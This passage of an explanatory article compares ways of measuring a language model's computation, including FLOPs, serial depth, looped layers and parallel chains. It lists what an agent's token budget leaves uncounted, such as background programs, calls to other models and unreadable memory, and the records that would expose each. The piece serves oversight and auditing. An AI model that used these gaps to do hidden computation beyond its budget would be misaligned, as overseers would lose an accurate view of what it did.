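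Adding six numbers in pairs takes only three rounds, so a model with about 60 layers should have enough depth for much longer lists. The limit probably comes from what the models have learned to do in one pass. Finding out what a particular model can do requires a test like this, because the depth calculated from its design only shows what might be possible.

Writing out reasoning doesn't always remove the limit. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether models can keep an exact count that isn't recorded in the text. Reasoning helped 12 of 13 models keep track of changing objects, but its median effect on counting was zero. The paper also warns that a closed model may still be reasoning when it is supposed to answer without it, because outsiders can't see the provider's hidden prompts or how the provider counts reasoning tokens.

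All these tests measure ability. They don't show how much computation a model did for any particular answer.

### One model, five ways to answer

This table applies the main measures to the 60-layer model with 37 billion active parameters. It excludes the question's tokens and assumes a one-token answer. It uses the $2N$ rule, which omits attention, because attention would add only one or two per cent at these lengths.

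| Method | Visible output tokens | Tokens processed | FLOPs | Serial depth (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 1 | 7.4 × 10^10 | 60 |
| 1,000 dots in the prompt | 1 | 1,001 | 7.4 × 10^13 | 60 |
| 1,000 written tokens | 1,001 | 1,001 | 7.4 × 10^13 | 60,000 |
| 16 chains of 1,000 tokens, one shown | 1,001 | 16,016 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 60,000 |
| 250 written tokens, every layer run four times | 251 | 251 | 7.4 × 10^13 | 60,000 |

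A count of all the tokens processed would reveal the extra arithmetic behind the dots and the parallel chains.

The looped model matches the FLOPs and depth of 1,000 written tokens while writing only 250. If the provider didn't disclose the loops, a reader counting tokens would conclude that the model had done a quarter of the work. The longest stretch of computation between written tokens also grows from 60 layers to 240, so the reader sees less of the process.

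Equal amounts of measured computation don't guarantee equally good answers, because running the same layers repeatedly can help less than using separate layers, and written tokens may carry little information from one step to the next.

### What a token budget limits for an agent

Suppose this model runs as an agent with a budget of 64,000 tokens for its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers. If the software enforces the budget strictly and the model runs each layer once per token, the budget limits the computation. With a KV cache, 64,000 tokens take about $8.3 \times 10^{15}$ operations, and attention accounts for more than 40 per cent of them. The serial depth can't exceed $64{,}000 \times 60$, or about 3.8 million layers, and will be lower because the model reads tool results instead of writing them.

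Several kinds of computation remain outside the budget:

| What the budget leaves free | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Processing earlier text again at each request | Tokens processed and tokens read from the cache, per request |
| Loops or extra positions for each token | The model version, its active parameters, and the loops and positions used per token |
| Parallel attempts with separate budgets | The number of chains and the length of each |
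| Calls to other models | The model and token counts for every call |
| Programs that the agent runs | The code and the processor time it used |
| Results saved from earlier tasks | The contents of the memory and a log of how they got there |

Repeated processing can add many tokens. If the agent makes 16 requests that each add 4,000 tokens, software without a cache processes 4,000 tokens for the first request, 8,000 for the second and so on, for a total of 544,000 tokens, or 8.5 times the budget.

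For parallel attempts, the number of chains shows how much arithmetic was added. If the software returns the best chain, that number also sets the KL bound on how far selection can shift the output. The gap between token count and computation is even larger when an agent runs programs. An agent can write a 50-token program that searches for an hour and prints one number. The token budget would include the program and the number but not the search, and the model's own FLOPs would also leave out the search.

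Saved results matter most for serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a system's depth as unbounded if it has unreadable long-term memory, because any amount of earlier computation could have produced its contents. If an agent keeps its notes in ordinary text and the developer logs every change, an investigator can at least follow how a result developed from one task to the next.

These records would show how much computation took place, but not whether it was useful. To find out, someone would have to rerun the task without some of the text, loops or attempts and see whether the result changed.
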